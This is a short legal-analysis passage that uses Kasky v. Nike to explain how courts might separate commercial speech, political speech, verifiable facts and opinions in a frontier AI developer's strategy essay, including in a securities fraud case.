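Courts can treat public relations as advertising. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), a Californian sued Nike over press releases and letters defending working conditions at the factories that made its shoes. Nike argued that it was taking part in a public debate. The California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that the statements were commercial speech because Nike was describing its own operations to potential customers. The state's laws on misleading advertising could therefore apply.

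A frontier developer that describes its own tests or security is in much the same position. An essay that urges Congress to pass a law is closer to political speech, which the First Amendment protects far more strongly. Many strategy essays contain both kinds of statement, and a court would assess each sentence separately.

Amodei's second essay, for example, raises questions of fact that records and witnesses could answer, including whether Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model and whether a security incident prompted the delay. His forecasts are opinions, which a plaintiff could challenge mainly by showing that he did not hold them or had left out something important about their basis. Whether six weeks is enough and whether the proposed law is wise are questions for voters and legislators.

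In a securities fraud case, a jury might have to decide whether Amodei knew that a particular statement in the essay was false, but no court would be asked whether the essay as a whole is sincere. The jury could find that he knew the statement was false and still learn little about how much he cares about preventing a catastrophe. It could also find every sentence accurate even if he wrote the essay mainly to impress investors.

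Even when a claim can be checked, a court may never rule on it. Nike settled a lawsuit over its statements about its factories for $1.5 million in 2003, and no court ever decided whether the statements were true.
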